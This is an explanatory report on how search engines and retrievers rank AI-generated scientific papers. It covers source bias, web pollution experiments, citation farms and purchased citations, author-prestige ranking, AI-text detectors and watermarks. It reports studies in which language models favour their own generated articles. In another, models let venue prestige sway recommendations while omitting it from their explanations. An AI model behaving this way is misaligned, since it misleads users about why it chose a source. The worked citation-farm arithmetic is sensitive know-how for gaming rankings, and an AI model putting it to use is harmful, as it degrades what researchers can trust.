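BM25 has shown the opposite preference in several tests. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found that the preference depends on whether the query is human-written or generated. They had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight collections and GPT-4 rewrite the queries. They measured which source ranked higher in the top 200 results, again on a scale from −1 for generated text to +1 for human text.

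BM25 favoured human-written documents in all eight collections when people wrote the queries. When GPT-4 wrote them, the preference weakened in every collection and sometimes reversed. It fell from +0.35 to +0.19 on MS MARCO and from +0.04 to −0.04 on SCIDOCS. Three other word-matching formulas gave similar results.

The BM25 formula has no term for authorship, but it scores documents higher when they use the same words as the query, and language models tend to choose similar words. For example, the rewritten documents often had "significant" where a person had written "important", and they used specialised terms such as "noncoding" less often. The more closely one source's vocabulary matched the queries, compared with the other's, the more BM25 favoured that source, with a correlation of 0.95.

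When a nurse types keywords into PubMed, generated papers have no obvious advantage at the BM25 stage, but they might have a small one when a search assistant writes its own queries. On SCIDOCS both preferences were slight, perhaps because human scientific prose is already formal.

### Style and soundness

All of these tests compare two texts with the same meaning, so a reader who finds the generated version first loses nothing in accuracy. The results show that some retrievers rank text higher for its style. Because no test paired a fabricated trial with a sound one, the results don't show that a retriever would rank the fabricated trial higher.

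A style preference could still help weak papers, because a fabricated study with polished prose might outrank a sound but awkwardly written one that fits the query about equally well. It would gain nothing over sound papers that a model had also polished, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that most new biomedical papers show signs of such help. As more authors use models, the preference will make less difference to how new papers rank against each other. It would mainly disadvantage papers from before 2023 and newer ones written without a model's help.

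### Filling a search pool with synthetic pages

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) varied the accuracy of generated text as well as its amount. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each from Google. They then added 20 synthetic documents per question, one at a time, which raised the synthetic share of the pool from zero to 67%. After each addition, they ranked the pool with BM25 and, separately, with a small language model, GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also wrote an answer from the results.

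The experiment used two kinds of synthetic document. For the first, GPT-5-nano combined several of the original pages into one article and worked in their most distinctive keywords, as a content farm might. For the second, it wrote an article without seeing the original pages, and a later step replaced facts with plausible but wrong ones. The table shows the synthetic share of the top ten results.

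| Synthetic share of pool | Combined articles, BM25 | Combined articles, language model | False articles, BM25 | False articles, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

Both rankers gave the combined articles more places than their share of the pool, but the answers hardly suffered. When the articles made up 67% of the pool, accuracy had fallen from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and risen from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. This isn't surprising, because GPT-5-mini, a larger model, judged 67% of the articles to be correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. The harm is the loss of independent sources, since eight of the ten results were now new versions of the same ten pages.

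At the two higher levels, false articles took 19% to 24% of the top ten places in BM25's rankings. This is far below their 50% to 67% share of the pool, though Yu and colleagues call it a critical vulnerability. BM25 can't detect factual errors, so the false articles probably ranked lower because they matched the questions less well. Only the combined articles had keywords from pages that Google already ranked highly. A forger who chose keywords as carefully would probably get more false articles into the top ten. Accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%, because the answering model cited almost none of the false articles.

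The language-model ranker kept the false articles out of the top ten almost completely, but it may not have done so by checking facts. At the highest level, each question had ten original pages and 20 false articles, and the originals took nearly every place in the top ten. Yet GPT-5-mini had judged 48% of the originals incorrect and 38% of the false articles correct. For an average question, about five originals judged incorrect therefore ranked above seven or eight false articles judged correct. The ranker must have responded partly to something other than correctness, such as how directly a page addressed the question.

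The experiment also used general web questions. A language model's training data may already contain many of the answers, which would help it detect a wrong name or number. The training data can't include the result of a trial published last week, so the model's success here is weak evidence that it could recognise invented data in a new paper.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

Some search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents found by a search. *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval* (Potthast, 2026) reports that language models favour generated content over authentic content during retrieval. Another study suggests that this preference may be mostly for text the model generated itself.

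In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer 1,019 questions using web pages they supplied. In each round, the model answered the question ten times. The researchers then had it expand one or more of its answers into articles, which they added to its sources for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen when the model's own articles were left out.

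In the most realistic version, the search covered a pool containing both the articles and the original pages. It returned the articles more often than their share of the pool would predict, perhaps because each was written to answer the question being searched. Among 742 questions comparing things such as products or restaurants, the share with collapsed answers rose from 7% at the start to 74% at the end.

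In the first round in which a model had one of its own articles among its sources, it cited that article 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. Quality explains part of the gap, since a judging model rated the model's own articles as more direct and better organised. But among pages with top marks for relevance, directness and organisation, the model still cited its own 38.2% of the time and the other pages 13.3% of the time. In a regression that included eight quality ratings, being the model's own work added 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, while being AI-generated added nothing.

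Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing company Graphite Growth, can't tell whether a model favours its own articles because of their style or because they match the answer it would have given anyway. Their questions also had no single right answer (one was about the best Twitch streamers), so a narrower answer wasn't necessarily less accurate. No similar experiment seems to exist for scientific papers. The nearest case would be a generated survey article. If a model writes a survey of migraine treatments and later retrieves it to answer a question about migraine, it may rely on the survey more than on the trials.

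### Correcting for source bias

Researchers have tried to remove source bias both during training and afterwards. Dai and colleagues added a term to the training objective to discourage a preference for generated text, and found that it worked. Huang, Bi and colleagues instead changed the irrelevant passages in the training examples. These are often "hard negatives", which rank high for the query but have no relevance label. The team replaced them with passages that people had labelled as relevant to other queries, so that the relevant and irrelevant passages were about equally well written. The average bias over 14 datasets shrank from −0.097 to −0.023.

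This also reduced average accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the retrievers' average score for placing relevant passages in the top five fell from 0.493 to 0.475. The score fell from 0.452 to 0.435 on SciFact but rose from 0.086 to 0.096 on SCIDOCS.

Other methods correct a trained retriever's output without retraining it. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of perplexity from 128 pairs of human and rewritten passages and subtract it from each document's score. The accuracy of the top three results usually fell by less than two points out of 100, but one retriever lost nearly eight on TREC-COVID. On SCIDOCS every loss was under one point, but the original accuracy was only 9 to 15 points, so the largest loss was about 7% of the original.

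The correction can also create a strong bias towards human text. To measure the bias, the team calculated ranking accuracy twice, counting only the human versions as relevant and then only the generated ones. For ANCE on SCIDOCS, the two figures differed by about 2% in favour of the generated versions before the correction, and by about 26% in favour of the human versions after it. Three other retrievers also strongly favoured human text after the correction. An engineer who applies the same correction to a scientific index without testing it there could replace a negligible bias with a large one.

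Huang, Bi and colleagues correct the document vectors instead. If *n* is the average direction from human to generated text, scaled to length 1, and *v* is a document's vector, the corrected vector is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *n*)*n*.

This removes the part of *v* that points along *n*. The team estimated *n* from 1,100 pairs of passages, none from the collection being tested. Over five datasets and five retrievers, 51% of the bias remained on average, compared with 64% for the perplexity correction. On SCIDOCS, one retriever's average went from −0.073 to −0.002 and another's only from −0.048 to −0.035. Because *n* overlaps with the direction that separates relevant from irrelevant passages, removing it could also discard some information about relevance.

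None of these corrections uses information about whether a paper is sound. The perplexity correction in effect raises the scores of text that is hard to predict, so the score of a sound trial in a smooth machine translation would fall relative to that of a clumsily written paper on the same subject, even if that paper's data were invented.

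## Ranking by citations, authors and journals

Citations should be harder to fake than polished text because they are supposed to come from other researchers. An author's record and a journal's name should also be harder to fake. But people can buy citations, and none of these signals helps much with a new paper by an unknown author.

### Why citations should resist a flood

A new paper gets a citation only when another author notices it and cites it. If the established researchers in a field publish 2,000 papers a year with 40 references each, they make 80,000 citations a year. That total stays the same if the number of weak papers in the field grows from 1,000 to 10,000. An engine that counted only these citations would leave most of the weak papers with counts at or near zero.

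However, Google Scholar counts references from nearly any document it indexes, including weak papers. In this example, 10,000 weak papers would add 400,000 citations, five times as many as come from the established researchers. Most would probably go to well-known genuine papers, but whoever generates the weak papers can choose to cite any paper.

Established researchers don't always choose references carefully either. Xu and colleagues, who surveyed researchers about copied references, cite an older estimate that authors copy a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers' reference lists without looking at the cited works. Weak papers can also gain citations without anyone cheating, as the three on vitamin D and depression probably did.

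Language models now choose some of the references, and it isn't clear which papers benefit. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier findings that models favour highly cited papers even more than people do. However, Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who started using language models cited somewhat less famous work.

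### How much citations count in Google Scholar

A 2009 study by Jöran Beel and Bela Gipp tried to infer how Google Scholar ranks results and found that citation counts had the most weight. A larger test in May 2019 compared Google Scholar's order with the order by citation count for 25 one-word and 25 two-word queries, with up to 1,000 results for each. On a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation, the correlation was about 0.7 for ordinary two-word searches and about 0.9 when the query words had to appear in the title.

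These correlations use the median citation rank at each position across 25 searches, which smooths out differences between searches, so the correlation within a single search would usually be lower. The queries were also deliberately broad and matched thousands of papers, so a narrow query might give a different result. In the same test, the order of results in Scopus and Web of Science had almost no relation to citations, except for a few days when Web of Science seemed to sort mainly by them.

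No newer measurement seems to exist. Google Scholar still lists citations among its ranking factors, but their weight could have changed since 2019.

### PageRank and a citation farm

An engine can give more weight to a citation from an important paper than to one from a paper that nobody cites. PageRank does this by letting each paper pass part of its own score to the works it cites. Ignoring a correction for papers that cite nothing in the index, the score of paper *p* is

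PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*).

The sum covers every paper *q* that cites *p*, *L*(*q*) is the number of works that *q* cites, and *N* is the number of papers in the index. The damping factor *d*, usually 0.85, is the share of a paper's score that it passes on. Every paper also gets a small starting score, *u* = (1 − *d*)/*N*, even if no one cites it.

Suppose somebody generates 100 papers that cite only one target. Nobody cites the generated papers, so each has a score of *u* and passes 0.85*u* to the target. The target's score is

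*u* + 100 × 0.85*u* = 86*u*,

or 86 times the score of an uncited paper.

A paper with one reference looks odd, so the attacker might have each paper cite 30 works, including the target. Each paper then passes only 0.85*u*/30 to the target, whose score falls to about 3.8*u*. The attacker can still use the other 29 references to cite other customers' papers.

For comparison, if every paper cites something in the index, the average score is *u*/0.15, or about 6.7*u*. A paper cited by 100 average-scoring papers, each with 30 references, scores about 20*u*. PageRank therefore gives those 100 citations nearly seven times the weight of the farm's, while a simple count weights them equally.

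But a larger farm of about 670 uncited papers, with 30 references each, would also bring the target to 20*u*. At the $15 a paper that Sakana AI quoted for its first system, the papers would cost around $10,000, or about $330 for each of 30 customers. The ranking is vulnerable to this because every paper gets a starting score just for being in the index.

### Starting from trusted papers

Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed TrustRank in 2004 as a defence against web spam. It uses nearly the same formula, but only a set of trusted documents gets a starting score. For papers, if *S* is the number of trusted papers, the score is

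TR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)*t*(*p*) + *d* × Σ TR(*q*)/*L*(*q*),

where *t*(*p*) is 1/*S* for a trusted paper and zero for any other.

If no trusted paper cites the farm's papers, directly or through a chain of citations, they all score zero. The target then gets 100 × 0.85 × 0 = 0, and adding a million more papers to the farm wouldn't change that.

| Who cites the paper | Citations | PageRank, in multiples of *u* | TrustRank |
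|---|---|---|---|
| 100 farm papers, each citing only the target | 100 | 86 | 0 |
| 100 farm papers, each citing 30 works | 100 | 3.8 | 0 |
| The other 19 papers in a closed ring of 20 | 19 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 100 average papers, each citing 30 works | 100 | 20 | depends on their links to trusted papers |

A single careless citation from a trusted paper would give the target some trust. If the trusted paper has score *s* and cites 30 works, the target gets 0.85*s*/30, or about 0.03*s*. Citations among the farm papers can then increase their total score, but only to 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times, what they receive from outside. Generating more papers therefore gains the attacker little compared with getting another citation from a trusted paper.

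The ranking therefore depends heavily on which papers are chosen as trusted. If the set includes every article in a journal, one corrupt special issue can pass trust to every paper it was paid to cite. If the set has no papers from a small field, sound work in that field may score zero. A sound paper posted yesterday also scores zero, because no trusted paper has had time to cite it.

### Planted and purchased citations

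In 2010 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé described how he had invented an author, Ike Antkare, and used SCIgen to generate about 100 papers under that name, which he made cite one another. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and Antkare's h-index reached 94, meaning that 94 of them had at least 94 citations each.

*Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) describes another experiment with an invented researcher and concludes that anyone could emulate Antkare. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) also reports that false papers inflated the citation counts on Google Scholar profiles.

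The trick still worked more than ten years later. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024), researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi used ChatGPT to generate 20 articles on fake news by an invented author at an invented university. They couldn't open an arXiv account without an institutional email address or an endorsement, but Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate accepted the papers. ResearchGate put them online immediately.

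The articles cited only each other and nonexistent papers attributed to the same invented author. Google Scholar indexed the nonexistent papers too and counted the citations to them. The author's profile showed 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which made him the 36th most cited researcher listed under "Fake News". Authorea deleted its copies after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

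The team then bought 50 citations for the invented author from a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The citations appeared in five papers, four of them consecutive articles in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. The text of two papers didn't mention any of the works in their reference lists, and the text of the other three left out between 69% and 90% of them. A peer reviewer who compared the text with the reference list would have noticed the omissions.

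Other authors seem to have been customers too. Ibrahim and colleagues linked any two of the journal's papers from that year that shared a reference, and found clusters of papers that kept citing the same people. In one cluster, eight papers cited the same 33 works by one author. Such overlaps can come from a seller who serves several customers, but they don't prove that anyone paid, because they can also come from a citation ring, a group of authors who agree to cite one another.

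To look for similar cases elsewhere, the team defined a citation concentration index. An author's index is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the author at least *n* times. One researcher on Google Scholar received 45 citations from each of 45 papers in a single year, 2,025 in total, which gives an index of 45. Most researchers in a random sample had an index of 1.

Famous researchers can also have a high index, because other papers often cite several of their works together. The team therefore multiplied the index by the share of an author's citations that come from those *n* papers. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on this adjusted index, while four researchers involved in known scandals scored above 5. In Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers, 14,441 researchers scored at least 2 and 485 scored at least 5.

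Fraud could be more or less common than these counts suggest. Some of the 485 may be pioneers of small fields, while an author who bought one citation in each of many papers would have an index of only 1. Microsoft Academic Graph also stopped at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT, and there seems to be no later count of this kind. Spreading purchased citations across many papers has probably become cheaper since then. If a paper with 30 references costs $15 to generate, each citation costs about 50 cents.

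Stricter indexes exclude many of these citations. The team compared five highly suspicious authors with similar researchers in the year when each received the most citations. Scopus lacked 96% of the suspicious authors' citations and 43% of the others'. An engine that counted only citations from journals in Scopus would therefore remove most of the inflation, but also many genuine citations.

These experiments all measured citation counts on author profiles, and none recorded where the papers appeared in an ordinary search. The motive for planting citations was presumably career advancement more than search traffic. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed staff at ten leading universities, and most respondents said they considered citations when judging candidates for a job or promotion. Of those, over 60% got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of about 30,000 people replied, so the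 percentages may not be typical. If Google Scholar still gives citation counts as much weight as it did in 2019, planted citations should also raise a paper in search results. The effect would be greatest on narrow topics, where genuine papers may have few citations.

### Papers too new to have citations

Search engines can't use citation counts to rank papers less than a month old. Chen and colleagues looked at preprints on topics related to language models and found that 64% of those from September and 80% of those from October still had no citations on 22 November 2026. First citations probably take longer in fields that move more slowly.

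An author's earlier record is available on the first day. Chen and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Ant Group, use it in KnowMe Paper Radar, a browser extension and command-line tool that orders new arXiv papers for a reader. The score of a paper is

score = relevance × author factor × report factor × freshness × penalties.

Relevance measures how well the title and abstract match the topics the reader has chosen, with a small adjustment for the authors' earlier work. The report factor is 1.25 for technical reports by companies and large teams, and 1 for other papers. Freshness falls with age after the first 30 days. For nearly all papers, the author factor is

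1 + 1.25(1 − e<sup>−*C*/8</sup>),

where *C* is the credit of the paper's strongest author. The credit comes from published rankings of computer scientists. With no known author, *C* is usually zero and the factor is 1. A top researcher in a leading role has a *C* of 12.5, which gives a factor of 1.99. If the other factors are equal, such a researcher's paper with a relevance of 12 scores 23.9 and outranks a stranger's paper with a relevance of 20.

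A forger could add a famous name to a generated paper, so KnowMe gives credit only if the author's affiliation or earlier co-authors also match. Before the developers added this rule, 46% of the credit in their library was based on names alone. A later rule divides an author's credit among closely related papers that the same first author posts within 30 days. In the first ten months of 2026, papers posted in such groups were about half as likely as other papers to reach the top tenth by citations.

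Scoring takes less than a quarter of a millisecond per paper and needs no language model. At that speed, an ordinary workstation could sort a month's arXiv submissions in about ten seconds.

For the main test, the team fixed its methods in advance and checked the citations of 10,386 papers from September and October 2026. Only 301 had a recognised author. Of these, 22.6% were in the top tenth of their month by citations, compared with 11.5% of papers from the same month with a similar number of authors. The gap shrank only a little when the team excluded citations from the papers' own authors and their institutions.

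The signal is real, but it misses most of the successful papers, since 722 of the 790 that reached the top tenth had no recognised author. The outcome is also crude. In October, 80% of papers were uncited, so one or two citations probably separated many of the successes from the rest. Fame itself also attracts early citations, so the test can't show that the papers were better. The team also checked acceptance at leading conferences and journals, which is closer to a judgement of quality. Papers with a recognised author did no better there, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a difference in either direction. Nobody checked whether any of the papers contained invented data.

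Readers benefited less than the doubled success rate suggests. For each month, the team compared the top tenth of KnowMe's ranking with the top tenth of a ranking by relevance alone. From May to August, 23.3% of the papers in KnowMe's top tenth became highly cited, versus 19.5% of those in the relevance ranking's top tenth. In September and October the advantage was only 1.1 percentage points, which could have been chance.

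In KnowMe's top 50 lists for 16 topics, papers with a recognised author took 58.4% of the places, compared with 8.2% when the team ranked by relevance alone. In one longer pool, two researchers accounted for 11 of the top 30 papers. A language model that saw only titles and abstracts judged KnowMe's top 50 slightly less relevant than the relevance-only top 50.

The developers tried to help unknown researchers by passing credit from established researchers to their co-authors, much as TrustRank passes trust through citations. To test this, they replaced the established researchers with equally active ones chosen at random and repeated the calculation 100 times. Credit from the random researchers predicted success about as well as credit from the established ones, so the tool gives this credit only a small weight. The developers left institutions out of the score, mainly because every measure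 they tried either favoured large institutions or reflected gaps in the rankings they started from.

KnowMe covers fast-moving topics in AI, and its developers did the testing themselves. They plan a blind test in which readers choose between the two kinds of list without seeing authors' names. The evidence so far suggests that an author's record can help readers decide what to read first, but is a poor reason to discard everything else.

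### Prestige when a chatbot picks the paper

Jinadu and colleagues tested whether language models judge papers by their content or by the reputation attached to them. They wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science. For each question, eight models had to recommend one of ten real papers, given each paper's title, abstract, venue, citation count, and authors with their affiliations and h-indexes. In a second run, the researchers swapped the venues, citation counts and author details between prestigious and obscure papers but left the titles, abstracts and list order unchanged.

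The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. Some of these changes may be random, because the models ran at their default settings and can give different answers to the same question. Random changes should roughly cancel out across many questions, however, and the overall pattern of choices shifted a lot:

| Paper's real standing | Share of candidates | Picks with real details | Picks with swapped details |
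|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Emerging (2024–2026) | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

The top papers lost 19.6 percentage points although their abstracts hadn't changed, so the true effect of the details is probably between a fifth of recommendations and the reported 39.2%.

A third run, in which some middling papers were given inflated citation counts and prestigious authors, institutions and venues, produced weaker evidence. The models chose these papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Adding fake prestige to one paper would therefore not reliably get it recommended, at least by those two models.

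The swap changed GPT-5.4's recommendation in 22.4% of cases and that of Llama 3.1, a small open model, in 63.2%. In a separate pilot with three small models, the venue had the most influence, followed by the authors' h-indexes and then citation counts. Affiliations had almost no influence.

Telling the models to judge only the abstract reduced how often they changed their answers from 44.2% to 31.4%. It reduced the share of explanations that mentioned prestige much more, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a user who checks the explanations for this bias could easily miss it. A milder instruction to ignore fame and citation counts barely helped overall. With it, the three commercial models changed their answers slightly more often, though the increase was significant only for the three combined.

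The test covered only computer science, with handwritten questions and one recommendation each. The models didn't search for the papers themselves, and the commercial ones ran without extended reasoning. Newer models, or models that read the full text, might rely less on reputation.

Jinadu and colleagues call the effect a bias because the user asked for the paper that best answered the question. An abstract doesn't reveal whether the data exist, so it is reasonable for the models to give some weight to the venue if its reviewers check more than the abstract and the record of where the paper appeared is genuine. That doesn't justify hiding from the user that the venue affected the choice, and it still leaves a sound paper from an unknown group at a disadvantage.

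Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which peer reviewers also favoured papers with a well-known author, and those papers then gathered citations faster. A search engine that ranks by citations can increase this advantage, because papers near the top get more readers and so more chances to be cited.

### Adjusting for field and age, or reserving places

Search engines can make citation rankings fairer by comparing each paper with others of the same age in the same field. A mathematics paper with four citations in a group that averages two would then count the same as a cancer paper with 40 in a group that averages 20. This corrects well for differences in citation rates between fields, and it stops old papers from ranking higher on age alone.

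Comparing papers only with others from the same month and field can't separate those with no citations, however. It also makes new papers' rankings easier to manipulate, because so few citations are needed to stand out. If 80% of a month's papers have none, a single citation puts a paper in the top fifth. Fifty purchased citations, which might have made little difference to one old paper, could lift 50 new ones. A famous author's papers will still tend to rank above an unknown author's from the same month and field.

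An engine could instead reserve places for unknown authors. KnowMe doesn't, but its developers required its ranking to keep at least 80% of the highly cited papers that a ranking by relevance would have found from authors with no earlier record. It kept 86% of these papers from May to August, but the developers had already seen the results for those months when they chose how much weight to give author credit. In September and October it kept only 73%. The final version kept 15 of 19 from the same two months when the team ignored the papers' ages. The samples are too small to show whether the protection is getting worse, but tuning on past papers clearly didn't guarantee the required 80%.

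Reserving places in search results for unknown authors would guarantee them some exposure, but a flood of weak papers would dilute it. Suppose an engine handles 1,000 searches a day on a topic and reserves two places in each list of results, which gives 2,000 appearances a day. If 100 newcomers' papers share these equally and 60 are sound, each paper appears 20 times a day, and sound work gets 60% of the appearances. If someone then adds 900 weak papers under invented names, each paper appears only twice a day, and sound work gets 6% of the appearances.

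A forger can easily invent new names, so the reserved places would attract the papers that ranking by citations and reputation is supposed to keep out. The engine would have to screen candidates for those places another way, by examining the papers or checking who submitted them.

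## Detecting generated and defective papers

A search engine could run a detector on every paper it indexes and use the score in its ranking, alongside text match and citations. The score is available on the day a paper appears, before anyone has cited it. How much it helps readers depends on what the detector measures. Text detectors respond to wording typical of language models. Defect screeners check for specific faults, such as a reused image or a reference to a nonexistent paper. Some newer measures are meant to assess how coherent a paper's reasoning is.

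### How text detectors work

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a free detector that compares the predictions of two language models. Many earlier detectors relied only on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict and is usually low for generated text. This method fails when the prompt is unusual. The team asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the result was harder to predict than typical human writing because few texts put those two words together.

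Binoculars therefore compares how surprising the text is with how surprising a text on that subject would be anyway:

score = surprise at the actual words / surprise at the words a second model would have predicted.

Binoculars detects generated text by dividing a language model's average surprise at the words of a text by its average surprise at a second model's predictions for the same text. Surprise at a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. An odd subject raises both averages together. For example, a generated text about a capybara had averages of 2.20 and about 3.0, for a score of 0.73. Binoculars classes any text that scores below 0.901 as generated.

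In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) explain how their company trained Pangram. They started with about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, almost certainly written by people, and had language models write counterparts to some of them on the same subjects. In most pairs, the two texts were so easy to tell apart that the classifier soon stopped learning from them. The developers therefore ran the half-trained classifier on the remaining human documents, generated counterparts to those it wrongly flagged as AI-generated, and trained it again on these harder cases.

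### Error rates on scientific text

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested the AI-text detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. They also had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 400 other abstracts. Pangram caught most of GPT-5's rewrites but missed most of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23.

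Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract and also write a new one from the article. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, though with a sample of that size the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%.

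*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) is the largest test of detectors on authors who write in a second language. It ran 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that authors had sent to an English editing company, and measured false alarms on those from 2018 to 2022. The false-alarm rates ranged from zero to 100%. Human editing raised the rate for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered it for MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%.

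| Detector | Test | Human text wrongly flagged | Model's text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Nakajima and Mizuno | 0.02% | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Pangram | Karr and colleagues, 2013–15 abstracts | 0% | 35.6% if polished, 2.6% if newly written |
| GPTZero | Karr and colleagues, 2013–15 abstracts | 0% | 62.4% if polished, 15.7% if newly written |
| Binoculars | Park and colleagues | 0.0% | not tested |
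| Fast-DetectGPT | Park and colleagues | 25.2% | not tested |
| RoBERTa | Park and colleagues | 93.1% | not tested |

Binoculars avoids false alarms in this table partly by flagging very little. Nakajima and Mizuno tried it and three other free detectors on the rewritten abstracts, and all four missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of it on research papers by second-language authors. Emi and Spero reported false alarms on 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates and on none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English. These results may not hold for research papers, and they come from Pangram's own test.

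Detectors do well when a text is entirely human or entirely generated. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 texts of each kind, some of them research abstracts. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers flagged at most 0.1% of passages from arXiv papers from 2022.

These false-alarm rates cover only text that people wrote unaided. For a search engine, the relevant rate is the share of all acceptable papers that would be wrongly flagged, including the many written with a model's help. Suppose that, among 1,000 sound papers, a model polished 400 of the abstracts as Gemini did in Karr and colleagues' test. Pangram would flag about 64% of the 400, or roughly 258 papers. Its false-positive rate as a filter for bad papers would then be 26%, even if it never flagged a paper written unaided.

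### Keeping up with new models

Detecting generated papers in an index is harder than detecting them among this year's submissions, because an index contains text from many generations of models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. One trained on rewrites by GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards. Detectors trained on rewrites by OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's. The failures mostly matched differences in vocabulary between versions.

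An engine could run all 23 detectors and flag a paper if any one of them does. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts, compared with about 21% if the detectors' mistakes were independent. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Indexed papers also cause practical problems for detectors. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists from the detector's intended uses and warns about errors in text extracted from PDFs. Much of an academic search engine's text comes from PDFs, and translation is one of the best reasons for a researcher to use a model.

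### Watermarks

A detector can look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the company running a model builds into its text, instead of guessing from style. When several words would fit equally well, such as "large" or "substantial", the model normally picks one at random. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

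In a simplified watermark, the key marks half of all possible words as favoured at each step. About 50% of the words in ordinary text are then favoured, while watermarked text might have 60%. In a passage with 100 free choices, 60 favoured words are two standard deviations above average, which happens by chance about one time in 40. With 1,000 free choices, 600 favoured words are more than six standard deviations above average, which is practically impossible by chance. A full paper therefore gives a much clearer result than an abstract. Code, formulas and exact facts leave a model few choices, so they carry little of the pattern.

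Watermarking requires the provider to add a pattern as the model writes and to let others test for it. European law now requires the marking. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and that about 190 organisations had by then signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* by the law firm Paul Weiss. Google has marked text from its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic marks all text from Claude models released since August and has added the mark to many older ones.

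Access to testing for Claude's watermark is restricted. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detection service in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Its examples don't include publishers or search engines. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) audited the watermark from outside, without access to the service, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how many keys it uses or when it skips the mark. A search engine would also need a separate test for each provider, and software that runs a downloaded model may not add a mark at all.

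Even a perfect watermark test would reveal little about a paper's quality. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and that translations carry the mark. The test would therefore flag a report of a careful hospital trial that a model had translated from Portuguese, but not a report of a trial that someone invented without AI help.

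### Screening for known defects

Defect screeners check for faults directly, whoever or whatever wrote the paper.

Some of the oldest faults come from software that disguised copied text by replacing words, including technical terms, with synonyms. "Artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness" and "breast cancer" became "bosom peril". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov named these *tortured phrases* in 2021. Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for thousands of them and for nonsense sentences generated by SCIgen, and volunteers examine the papers it finds. A tortured phrase is strong evidence that nobody read the paper carefully. But language models use the correct terms, so this method mostly catches papers produced with older tools.

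Paper-mill classifiers flag papers that resemble known paper-mill products. Three journals were testing a classifier that had flagged nearly a tenth of cancer papers, Lacsina reported in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* (Gulf News, July 2026). The classifier's developers compare it to a spam filter and want an expert to examine every flagged paper. It can miss papers from mills that have changed their methods, and it can flag honest but routine studies.

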